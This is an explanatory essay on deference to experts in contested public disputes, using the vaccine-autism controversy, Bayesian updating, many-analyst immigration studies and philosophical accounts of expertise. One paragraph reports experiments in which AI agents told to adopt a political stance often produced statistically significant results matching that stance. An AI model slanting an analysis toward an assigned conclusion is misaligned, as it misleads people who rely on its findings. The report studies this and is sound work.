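# Who should decide what is true in contested public disputes: evidence, expertise and deference to specialists

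## The question and the terms it needs

People who disagree publicly about a factual matter often also disagree about who or what should settle it. Some point to the research, some to specialists, some to the government and some to their own judgement. Philosophers study this problem in social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that deals with how people learn from one another. Judges face it when a case depends on expert evidence, and health agencies, newspapers and companies that build AI systems to answer questions face it too.

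The dispute over vaccines and autism shows how far these sources can disagree. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) examined 31 studies and again found no causal link, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). Specialists at UC Davis Health (2026), a university medical centre in California, weighed the evidence and also concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. But officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now state on the agency's *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that President Trump ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines that August and publicly blamed the shots for rising autism, although his health secretary,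 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had searched for more than a year without producing evidence of a link.

Many adults are unsure whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults about this claim in May 2026. Two-thirds had heard it, and 36% of parents thought it definitely or probably true. At least half of all adults called it only "probably true" or "probably false".

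### Four meanings of "decide"

Whether a vaccine causes autism doesn't depend on what anyone decides. Either the injection raises some children's chance of developing the condition or it doesn't, and the answer would stay the same if the WHO, the CDC and every parent in the country voted the other way. The philosopher John Hardwig wrote that truth claims "cannot be established by an appeal to authority" in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), a paper that otherwise defends such appeals. Decisions do create some facts. A vaccine is on the recommended schedule because officials put it there, and a defendant becomes a convicted criminal when a court convicts. But decisions don't make ordinary empirical claims true, so a president who changes what the government recommends for children doesn't change how the vaccine affects them.

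What an individual should believe is a separate question, because people have different evidence. Feldman and Conee (1985) argued in *Evidentialism* that whether a belief is justified depends on the quality of the believer's evidence for it. On that view, a justified belief can be false. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples, a patient whose report shows anaemia has good reason to think she is anaemic even though she isn't. Worsnip argues in *Deference to Experts* that people who distrust vaccine researchers need not be irrational, even if the researchers are reliable, since nobody can simply see who is reliable. But on the evidentialist view, it is arguably not enough for these people to regard the researchers as biased; they need good evidence of the bias.

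Institutions face a different problem. A health agency has to recommend something this year, even if the research is incomplete and people disagree. It may reasonably act on a claim it thinks improbable. For example, a regulator who sees a one in ten chance that a batch of medicine is contaminated will recall the batch. An agency or court also has official authority, the right to issue decisions that bind others even if it is wrong about the facts. This authority changes what people do more easily than what they believe. Parents can comply with a school's vaccination requirement while still thinking the vaccine harmful. The public also does not automatically trust official announcements. KFF's *Trust and Confidence in the CDC Remain at Low Point* (2026) reports that only 47% of adults trusted the CDC at least "a fair amount" for reliable vaccine information.

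A further question is who may choose how much proof is enough, and the CDC's phrase "have not ruled out" depends on the answer. Population studies cannot exclude effects of every size in every subgroup of children, so the phrase would be true of almost any exposure and almost any disease. Whether a long run of studies without a link is enough to say "vaccines do not cause autism" depends on a threshold, and a sensible threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. False reassurance would leave children exposed to a preventable harm, while a false alarm leaves them without protection from measles, which is the harm the UC Davis specialists had in mind when they described refusing vaccines for fear of autism as dangerous. Statistical training helps people estimate how likely each mistake is, but it gives them no special right to say how bad each one would be or who should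 bear the risk.

Many arguments about experts go wrong because they confuse these questions. "Scientists don't get to decide what's true" is correct about what makes a claim true, but people often use it as a reason to ignore scientists when forming a belief, and that doesn't follow. Similarly, a government's decision may be a good reason to fill in a form but a poor reason to change one's mind about biology.

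### Credence, evidence and testimony

A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone about to toss a fair coin, for example, should have a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. KFF's four answers are a coarse version of this scale, with "definitely false" near 0 and "probably true" somewhere above 0.5. Two parents with credences of 0.45 and 0.1 might both say "probably false", but they could behave quite differently at the clinic. Public verdicts are coarser still, usually just true, false or undecided, and turning a credence into one of these requires picking a threshold.

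First-order evidence bears directly on the claim in dispute. An example is the rate of autism diagnoses among vaccinated and unvaccinated children in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, a study of 657,461 children born in Denmark. Higher-order evidence is about how well someone, including oneself, can judge the first-order evidence. If a reader of the Danish study discovers that she has misunderstood hazard ratios, the figures the researchers used to compare the two groups, she has learnt nothing new about vaccines, but she should be less confident in her conclusion about them.

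Philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which one person tells another something, in or out of court, as when a garage attendant tells a driver that the oil level is fine. Deference means forming a belief on a source's word instead of on one's own assessment of the first-order evidence. A patient defers when he believes a cardiologist who says his irregular heartbeat is harmless, without trying to read the ECG himself. The cardiologist is an expert, someone substantially more reliable than most people on questions in a given field, and the patient is a layperson. Both terms are relative to the question, so the same cardiologist is a layperson about immigration and the welfare state.

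### Hardwig's argument for dependence

Hardwig began by listing some of the many things he believed without having the evidence himself: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine what it would take to collect the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not doing it for all of them, and for some he doubted that he had the talent. Having struggled with first-year calculus, he suspected that he might never be able to have the evidence for relativity, however long he worked at it.

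His argument concerns an expert, A, a layperson, B, and a claim, p. A has evidence for p from long and systematic inquiry. B has not carried out that inquiry and perhaps never could. B cannot assess the merits of A's results and may not even understand them. But B has good reason to think that A has done the work, and Hardwig argues that this gives B good reason to believe p. His main support is that people in any complex culture hold a very large share of their beliefs in this way, so all those beliefs would be irrational if he were wrong. The members of a culture would also become less rational as it came to know more, because each of them could check a smaller fraction of its knowledge.

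B could study the subject and stop depending on A. Hardwig grants that this can work for a particular expert, but someone who tried it with every expert would end up with crude and untested beliefs about nearly everything. B could also sensibly ask other specialists whether A is competent, but would then depend on them. Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself. This idea is close to what philosophers now call the preemption view, according to which an expert's judgement replaces a layperson's own reasons on the matter.

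The paper's strongest challenge to the usual picture is its example of how scientists work. Hardwig took a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, which reported measurements of short-lived "charmed" particles, and asked one of them, William Bugg, how the team had done it. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 promising events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. One group spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory as the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

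Hardwig admits that this is an extreme case. His everyday example is the footnote. On his account, most footnotes that cite other work are appeals to authority, and a scientist who builds on a cited result relies on its author much as a layperson relies on an expert. The Danish vaccine researchers likewise relied on the people who gave the vaccines, made the diagnoses and recorded both, because they took their data on 657,461 children from national registries instead of examining the children themselves.

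Hardwig offers two accounts of who knows a result when no single person holds all the evidence for it, and leaves the reader to choose. Either a person can know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim, or the community knows it and no individual does. One could also deny that cooperative science produces knowledge at all, but he finds this unattractive. Both of his accounts imply that people who do their own research still rely on others, which matters more for public disputes than the choice between them. A parent who reads the Danish paper instead of asking a doctor moves her trust from the doctor to the researchers, the registry staff and the journal's reviewers, about whom she probably knows less.

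### Is an expert's word evidence?

Hardwig also claimed that when B believes p on A's word, B's reasons are not evidence for p, but only evidence that A knows what A is talking about. He argued that the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence, and that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has looked at the matter directly. If he is right, deferring to experts means believing without evidence, which gives people who pride themselves on following the evidence an excuse to ignore experts.

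Worsnip reports that recent work has moved away from this claim because it relies on an unnecessarily narrow notion of evidence. In a perfectly good sense, a reliable person's saying that p is evidence for p. This seems right, and it shows where Hardwig's first ground fails. B gains evidence by hearing about the data in A's laboratory, even though the data themselves are no stronger. If A is more likely to assert p when p is true than when it is false, then hearing A assert p should raise B's credence in it. Similarly, a thermometer reading should raise a father's credence that his child has a fever, even if he does not know how thermometers work.

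Hardwig anticipated the objection in a footnote. He argued that evidence for p ought to count against evidence for the opposite, yet when A disagrees with another expert, C, it is A's findings that count against C's, and B's reasons for trusting A add nothing. He also thought that B could have good reason to trust A even when no evidence for p exists. Neither point looks decisive. For someone who can't read the findings, hearing C contradict A is normally a reason to be less sure, just as conflicting evidence would be. And the report on the swapped blood sample was misleading, but it was still evidence of anaemia. Hardwig's fallback claim, that B's reasons depend on A's, still holds. If A's work turns out to be worthless, B has no support left for p. Almassi takes roughly this position in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejecting the "no-evidence thesis" while keeping Hardwig's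 point about how much experts depend on one another.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to another of Hardwig's descriptions, that a layperson's trust in an expert is "blind". If it were, it would be hard to see how anyone could be justified in it. Goldman gives two examples in which a hearer can use information about the speaker to judge whether to accept a claim, without checking the claim itself. In the first, a stranger in the street utters a sophisticated mathematical proposition, and whether to accept it depends partly on whether the stranger turns out to be a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. In the second, someone sits in a parked car with closed eyes, listening to a bystander describe the make and colour of each passing vehicle, then looks up and finds that the bystander is wearing a blindfold.

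Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, go further and hold that a bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to accept it even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. Goldman leaves that question open but points out that such default trust doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, since the hearer can't accept both claims. A parent who has read both the WHO committee's conclusion and the CDC's web page faces such a contradiction and has to find out something about the people behind each.

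Reaching a public verdict therefore takes several steps. Specialists gather and assess the first-order evidence. Everyone else decides which specialists to believe, how much to believe them, and how to combine their opinions when they differ. Somebody then has to set the standard of proof, and a court, an agency, a panel, a crowd or an AI system announces a verdict.

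## How evidence bears on a disputed claim, and why it may not end the dispute

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much a piece of evidence should change someone's credence in a claim. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability of a claim with the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4:1, and a credence of 0.2 to odds of 1:4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

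new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Ana puts the odds that it doesn't at 1:4, and Ben puts them at 4:1. Researchers then report that they found no link, and both agree that this report was 100 times more probable if the vaccine doesn't cause autism than if it does. Ana moves to 25:1 and Ben to 400:1, which are credences of about 0.96 and 0.998, so for most purposes they now agree. If the report had been only twice as probable, they would have ended at 1:2 and 8:1, or about 0.33 and 0.89, almost as far apart as they began.

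Ben's odds are sixteen times Ana's both before and after the report, whatever the ratio. Strong evidence brings them together only because it pushes both credences close to 1, where a sixteenfold difference in odds is a small difference in credence. Enough weak evidence would do the same, since seven independent studies with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 128. So people who keep receiving informative evidence and agree about how strong it is should end up close together, but in public disputes they often disagree about its strength.

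### What distrust does to a study

Suppose a sound study would report no link with probability 0.9 if the vaccine is harmless and 0.009 if it is harmful, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100. But Ana suspects that a drug company may have corrupted the study, and a corrupt study would report no link with probability 0.9 either way. If she thinks corruption is as likely as not, the probability of the report is still 0.9 if the vaccine is harmless, but it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.009, or about 0.45, if the vaccine is harmful. Her likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.

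| Chance that the study is corrupt | Likelihood ratio | Ana's odds afterwards (from 1:4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25:1 |
| 1% | 50 | 13:1 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.3:1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1:2 |

Even a small suspicion of corruption limits how much a study can persuade someone. The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the chance of corruption, so for Ana it can't exceed 2, however large or carefully designed the study is. Evidence about the researchers' honesty might persuade her where a bigger sample won't.

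Whether more studies would help Ana depends on how she thinks the corruption works. If each study independently has an even chance of being corrupt, seven of them give a combined ratio of about 120. If a single hidden influence has corrupted either all of them or none, the combined ratio stays below 2 even after a thousand studies. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, cited more than 40 studies by independent researchers across seven countries, involving over 5.6 million people (quoted in Pharmacy Times, *CDC's Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*). The seven countries should matter more to Ana than the 5.6 million people, because a single influence is much less plausible if it has to reach researchers in all of them.

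The report should also change what Ana thinks of the study. She thought the vaccine was probably harmful, so she did not expect an honest study to find no link. Her credence that the study is corrupt therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.83. Ben's credence, starting from the same 0.5, would rise only to 0.55. Ana will then discount the same team's next paper even more heavily. Her arithmetic is correct, but her evidence may not support the 0.5 she started with.

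### Duhem's problem and moving apart

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists can't test a hypothesis on its own, because it yields a prediction only when combined with background assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, either the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which. For example, the hypothesis that the vaccine causes autism predicts more diagnoses among vaccinated children only if doctors recorded the diagnoses properly, the researchers reported them honestly, and no other difference between the groups hid the effect. Someone who wants to keep the hypothesis can always reject one of these assumptions instead.

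Duhem thought that scientists had to rely on "good sense" to decide where the fault lay. Bayes' rule makes this a little more precise, since it assigns more of the blame to whatever was less probable beforehand. That is why Ana blames the study more than Ben does.

The same evidence can even move two people in opposite directions. Suppose Ben trusts the health agency that announces the result, and his ratio is 100. Ana believes that the agency publicly reassures people mainly when it has something to hide. She puts the probability of the announcement at 0.6 if the vaccine is harmful and 0.3 if it is harmless, so her ratio is one half. Ben's odds that the vaccine is harmless go from 4:1 to 400:1, and Ana's go from 1:4 to 1:8.

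Psychologists call this belief polarization and have often treated it as a sign of irrationality. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argued that some of it is consistent with Bayes' rule. They used Bayesian networks, diagrams of how hypotheses and data depend on one another, to identify when two people with opposing beliefs should both become more confident, when both should become less confident, and when only one should become more confident. In earlier simulations for *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, they found that polarization was fairly common among the Bayesian models they considered. One therefore can't infer irrationality from divergence alone, though people who diverge in real disputes may still be reasoning badly, since their background beliefs may be unfounded.

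However, as Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*, standard Bayesian assumptions make *predictable* polarization irrational, whatever people's background beliefs or patterns of trust. This is because a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she might have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. With the even chance of corruption, Ana's credence that the vaccine is harmless is 0.2. She thinks there is a 54% chance that the study will report no link, which would raise her credence to 0.33, and a 46% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 0.04. The weighted average is 0.2. If she knew beforehand that reading the study would make her more suspicious of the vaccine whatever it reported, she would be violating this requirement. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, so he rejects the standard assumptions.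 But anyone who accepts them can test their own reasoning by asking what result would have moved them the other way.

### What the Danish study narrowed down

The Danish study of MMR shows how much good data can achieve. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, Anders Hviid and three colleagues followed 657,461 children born to Danish-born mothers between 1999 and 2010, from their first birthdays until August 2013. Over about five million child-years of follow-up, psychiatrists diagnosed 6,517 of them with autism. About 95% of the children received the vaccine, and 31,619 did not.

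The hazard ratio is the rate of new diagnoses among vaccinated children divided by the rate among unvaccinated children of the same age, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The researchers adjusted it for birth year, sex, other vaccines, autism in siblings, and a score built from risk factors such as the parents' ages and low birthweight. The adjusted ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. If nothing biased the study, intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio in 95% of repetitions. Even the top of the interval is only a 2% increase, or roughly two extra diagnoses for every 10,000 children, since about 1% of the children had a diagnosis.

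If we treat the estimate as normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, we can convert the interval into rough likelihood ratios. The result is then about a million times more probable if the vaccine has no effect than if it raises the autism rate by 20%. The ratio falls to about 200 for a 10% increase and only about 2 for a 2% increase. So a single study can almost eliminate one version of a claim while providing little evidence against another, and people who argue about whether "the link" has been ruled out may have different versions in mind.

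"Not ruled out" could also refer to a small group of children. Only 838 children in the study had a sibling with autism when it began, and only five of the autism cases among them were in unvaccinated children. The hazard ratio was 2.69, but the interval ran from 0.58 to 12.43, so the result was compatible with anything from a large reduction in risk to a twelvefold increase. When the researchers updated each child's sibling history over time instead of fixing it at the start, the ratio fell to 1.15, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.87. Anyone who quotes the 2.69 as a warning also has to explain why the vaccine seemed to protect girls, for whom the ratio was 0.79 and the whole interval lay below 1. The researchers reported 22 subgroup comparisons, and chance would produce one or two striking results among that many.

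The researchers concluded that even tiny increases in risk were unlikely, "assuming unbiased results", but the results may be biased. They had the dates of diagnosis but not of first symptoms, and parents who noticed symptoms early may have avoided the vaccine, or may have visited the doctor more often and so been more likely to have their child vaccinated. Bias of this kind could push the ratio either way. A reader who thinks there is a one in ten chance that such problems make the study worthless can't get a ratio above 10 from it, even against a 20% increase in risk. The study's main comparison also concerns only MMR, while the CDC's statement is about infant vaccines in general, so evidence on the other vaccines has to come from other studies.

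According to *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, CDC officials reason that because a causal link is "not ruled out", the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim". That doesn't follow, because evidence can support a claim very strongly without making the alternative impossible.

### Seventy-three teams with one dataset

Evidence has done much less to narrow the dispute over immigration and support for the welfare state. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from a long-running international survey that asks whether government should be responsible for things like health care, housing and jobs, and covered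 31 countries in up to five different years between 1985 and 2016. The teams also received figures on how many immigrants each country had and how fast that number was changing.

The organisers tried to remove the usual incentives to find something exciting. Every researcher who finished became a co-author whatever the result. Each team first reproduced an earlier paper that had found no general effect, and then had to submit a plan before running its own analysis.

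Even so, the teams' results conflicted. Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models. Weighting the teams equally, a little over half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Of the teams' 89 conclusions (some teams gave two), 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. Unless immigration has opposite effects on different policies, or its level and its rate of change have opposite effects, at least a sixth of the estimates were statistically significant in a direction that does not match the true effect. Someone who read only one of these analyses in a journal could not have known whether its estimates were among them.

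Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They identified 166 decisions in the teams' work, such as which countries to include and how to combine the survey questions, and used the 107 that at least three teams had made. Even after they accounted for these decisions and the teams' expertise and prior beliefs, 95.2% of the variance in the estimates remained unexplained. No two models were identical. Teams also interpreted similar numbers differently. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the variation in conclusions. Part of the trouble was that the question did not define what would count as support. The organisers had left that to the teams, and some teams that "rejected" the hypothesis had found only inconclusive results.

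This dataset probably allowed so much more freedom than the Danish one partly because immigration varies between countries and years, not between the people in a survey. The survey is very large, but it offers only about 107 combinations of country and year to compare, and those countries also differ in wealth, history and other ways. Hviid and colleagues could compare hundreds of thousands of children within one country. They also tried other reasonable methods. Counting only children with at least two recorded diagnoses gave 0.99, and replacing their risk score with the separate factors behind it gave 0.94. One team checking its own work is a weaker test than having 73 teams do the analysis. But the same group's earlier study of 537,303 other Danish children had given 0.92 for autistic disorder, and researchers in Poland, Japan, Britain and the United States had also found no association.

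### Did the teams' politics matter?

The researchers may have found what they wanted to find. Before the teams saw the data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The 2022 paper reported that the answers did not explain the results. But Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same 1,253 estimates and concluded that the answers did explain the results.

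They sorted the 71 teams into 31 pro-immigration, 31 moderate and 9 anti-immigration ones. The average estimates differed only slightly, at 0.014, −0.008 and −0.019 respectively. Adjusting for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience widened the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams to 0.085. *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (Borjas and Breznau, 2024), an earlier version of the work, put the tenth percentile of all the estimates at −0.071 and the ninetieth at 0.052, so the adjusted gap covers about two-thirds of that range.

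Five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. They included whether to measure immigration as a level or as a yearly change, whether to use all the countries, and whether to add the 2016 survey. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that produced the most negative estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those that produced the most positive. Other participants, who rated descriptions of the models without seeing the results, gave the moderate teams the highest average score.

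Borjas and Breznau think the 2022 analysis missed this because it held the teams' design choices constant. If politics affects results through those choices, holding them constant hides the effect. This is like asking whether training makes runners faster while comparing only runners who are equally fit. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't establish that politics had an effect.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argued that they depend on a coding error. Four teams were each the only one in their disciplinary category, so adjusting for discipline left them with no team to be compared with and effectively excluded 80 estimates that ran against the ideology hypothesis. When those estimates were included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also objected that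 the association was close to zero before the adjustment and that the original paper hadn't explained why discipline would have masked it. According to a blog post on the exchange, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they ran 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, the original and two similar ones. A reader commented under the post that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they expect it to reduce support for welfare, so it isn't clear which result a pro-immigration researcher would want.

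In reply, Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, called the charge of a coding error "simply false" and stood by their conclusions. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas added that their critics had published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which they took as a sign that the critics might be biased. This concern is fair up to a point. If a checker would report "not robust" whatever the truth, the report alone would carry little weight, like Ana's corrupt study. But other researchers can inspect the four teams and the 84 models themselves, so they don't have to rely on the critics' report.

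Both sides can point to many models. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found an effect, at a lenient threshold of significance, in 88% of them. Two pairs of analysts have therefore used the same data to reach opposite conclusions about why researchers who share a dataset disagree. The evidence for political bias here looks weak, because it rests on nine anti-immigration teams and on an adjustment that four teams can overturn. Borjas and Breznau call it exploratory. Even if they are right, politics would explain only a little of the spread. Their main regressions, with all the adjustments included, account for about 7% of the variation in the estimates, so a panel of politically neutral analysts would still have disagreed.

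Experiments with AI agents can test the role of motive more directly, because the experimenter assigns the politics. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers told AI agents to take a pro- or anti-immigration point of view and then analyse the same data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports a repeat of this experiment in which 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significant positive ones. This shows that a motivated analyst can get either answer from the dataset. But the researchers also tried two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, and none of those agents reported a significant result that matched its assigned politics, so the bias isn't inevitable even with these data.

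### How typical is the immigration case?

Researchers may have picked questions for many-analyst projects because they expected disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to avoid this by sampling 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They took one claim from each study and had at least five people reanalyse the original data behind each claim, for a total of 504 reanalyses.

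The researchers measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, but that is a demanding standard, since an effect of 0.2 is conventionally called small. With a tolerance of 0.20, the share was 57%. In all, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts usually agreed about the direction of an effect but disagreed about its size. This is much less alarming than the immigration results, although all the reanalysts of a given claim agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims.

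Agreement was no closer when the reanalysts had more statistical expertise or when the samples were larger. But nearly half of the conclusions from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. This makes sense because random assignment removes many of the choices about what to adjust for. The true agreement could be higher or lower than these figures suggest. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they couldn't get or whose published results they couldn't reproduce, and the reanalysts had seen the original papers, which may have led some to copy the method and others to look for a different one.

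A replication tests the same claim on different data, so it can reveal whether the original data were a fluke, which a reanalysis can't. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports the results of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Researchers in the programme attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. They found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers when each paper counted equally. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

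As with the Danish study, what a failed replication shows depends on the version of the claim. The typical SCORE replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so a failure is more than 200 times as probable if there is no effect as it is if the original estimate was right. A failure is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across the thirteen definitions of success that the researchers applied. Studies that overestimate an effect by luck are more likely to produce a positive finding, and the researchers selected only positive findings, so they should have expected the replications to show somewhat smaller effects.

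These results cover only part of science, so they don't show that half of it is wrong. SCORE covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and Aczel and colleagues also sampled only the social and behavioural sciences. Both drew on papers from 2009 to 2018. The immigration project tested a single hypothesis in a single collection of data. None of the three sampled vaccine epidemiology, physics or chemistry. Breznau and colleagues suggest that social research may be unusually variable because it has no precise laws to constrain the analysis, but they add that brain scans, genetic data and telescope data involve even more complicated processing, and they leave open how other fields would do. The SCORE researchers mention that replications in preclinical cancer biology have had similarly poor results, so the natural sciences aren't necessarily more reliable.

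SCORE's success rate is a reasonable starting point for judging a single striking paper from one of the fields it covered. It is a poor guide to a claim that many groups have tested with different data, because their results are much more specific evidence about that claim. A parent who cites the replication crisis as a reason to doubt the research on vaccines and autism is relying on an average from other fields instead of the studies of that question, which include repeated tests in several countries.

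## Expertise, official authority and value judgements

A parent who can't assess the Danish registry study can ask someone who can, but she first has to decide who that is. Worsnip distinguishes two meanings of "expert". On the status conception, an expert on a subject is anyone the public treats as a privileged authority on it. On the reliability conception, an expert is someone with a record of being right about it.

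He thinks this creates a dilemma for the advice to defer to experts. A parent can easily look up who holds a chair in epidemiology or sits on a government committee, but that status doesn't guarantee that someone deserves trust, because people can acquire it while being misinformed, dishonest, or biased by their politics or by what attracts grants. Reliable people do deserve trust, but a layperson can't easily identify them. Checking whether someone has usually been right requires an independent way of knowing the right answers, and anyone who has that hardly needs the expert.

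Worsnip tentatively suggests treating people as experts if they have the status of experts and we lack strong reasons to think them unreliable. This is a sensible default, but it won't settle many arguments, because people who distrust vaccine researchers usually believe they have such reasons.

### What makes someone an expert

Goldman's 2001 definition, a version of the reliability conception, is that an expert has more true beliefs about a field than the vast majority of people, or fewer false ones, and can work out answers to new questions in it. Goldman added that experts must reach some absolute standard, since it isn't enough to know slightly more than people who know nothing. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, illustrates this with Ptolemy and Franz Gall. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his time, although schoolchildren now know things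 about the solar system that he didn't. Gall, who judged people's personalities from the shape of their skulls, was never an expert on personality, because nobody can competently judge it that way.

Grundmann argues that counting true and false beliefs gives the wrong results. A gullible person may pick up more true beliefs than a careful one, along with many more false ones. Someone who suspends judgement about nearly everything has few false beliefs but can answer few questions. A specialist who forms thousands of beliefs about a subject may hold more false ones than someone who has never thought about it.

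One could instead require experts to be able to form many beliefs reliably. Grundmann's counterexample is Max, who can't do advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers all his questions. Max can therefore give a true answer to almost any mathematical question, but he isn't a mathematician. Requiring knowledge doesn't exclude him either, since he gains knowledge from Andrew. Requiring understanding would exclude him, but Grundmann thinks it would also exclude Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to many hard problems without having proofs. That example is debatable, because a mathematician can understand a good deal about why a result holds before proving it. Grundmann's own definition requires an expert to have more evidence about the field than most people, to reason from it more reliably, and to be competent enough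 as a result.

Other philosophers have defined experts by what they do for others. Goldman proposed in 2018 that experts are people who can help laypeople solve problems they couldn't solve alone. Michel Croce replied in 2019 that experts are people who can help their discipline make progress. Grundmann rejects Goldman's definition because a brilliant researcher may be a hopeless teacher. He rejects Croce's because a specialist who can no longer speak or write after a stroke can't contribute to research, but is still an expert if she thinks clearly about her field. Mathematicians have also greatly advanced biology without being experts in it.

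Croce's account still seems to identify something that matters in public disputes. Max is as useful as Andrew to someone who only wants an answer, but he couldn't tell if Andrew made a mistake, or answer a critic's new objection while Andrew was away. People who doubt vaccine research keep raising new objections, so somebody has to be able to investigate them.

We can describe Max's position more exactly using a distinction from Croce's *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*. Croce distinguishes an expert from an epistemic authority, which is a source in a much better position than you to get a question right. An expert on football tactics is an expert no matter who is asking, but she may be an epistemic authority only for some people, because she may know far more than an amateur coach and no more than her own mentor. A student who has taken one course on Baltic literature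 is not an expert, but she can be an authority for a friend who has never heard of any Baltic writers. Croce also thinks that a full epistemic authority must have a relationship with the layperson, so that she can respond to his needs. This seems too strict for public disputes, where people mostly rely on specialists they will never meet.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with only interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it fluently with those who do. Collins gained interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. In 2006 he and one of these physicists answered the same questions about the field, and nine other researchers tried to identify the physicist from the answers.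 Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

A good science journalist or a judge who has heard many similar cases might have some of this expertise and, unlike Max, could follow a new argument. But the test measured whether Collins sounded like a physicist, and someone can sound like one while being wrong about a contested result.

Collins and Evans also insist that some experts have no credentials. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated hill farms in northern England, government scientists tested a treatment on sheep in fenced plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would do badly when fenced in. According to the sociologist Brian Wynne, the scientists later abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given. Similarly, parents of autistic children often know more than epidemiologists about which services help and what daily life is like. This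 is real expertise, but it does not cover what caused the autism.

### Where real expertise exists

We can't tell from a definition which fields have any experts. Gall, after all, had followers and a reputation. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed this problem in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied professionals such as fire commanders, whose quick decisions were often excellent. Yet they found that they largely agreed about when to trust an experienced person's intuition.

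They gave two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable signs are reliably connected to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice to learn these regularities, with prompt, clear feedback. For example, experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before the blood test shows it. Infected babies look and behave subtly differently, and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. The environment doesn't have to be fully predictable, since good poker players are skilled even though they often lose a hand.

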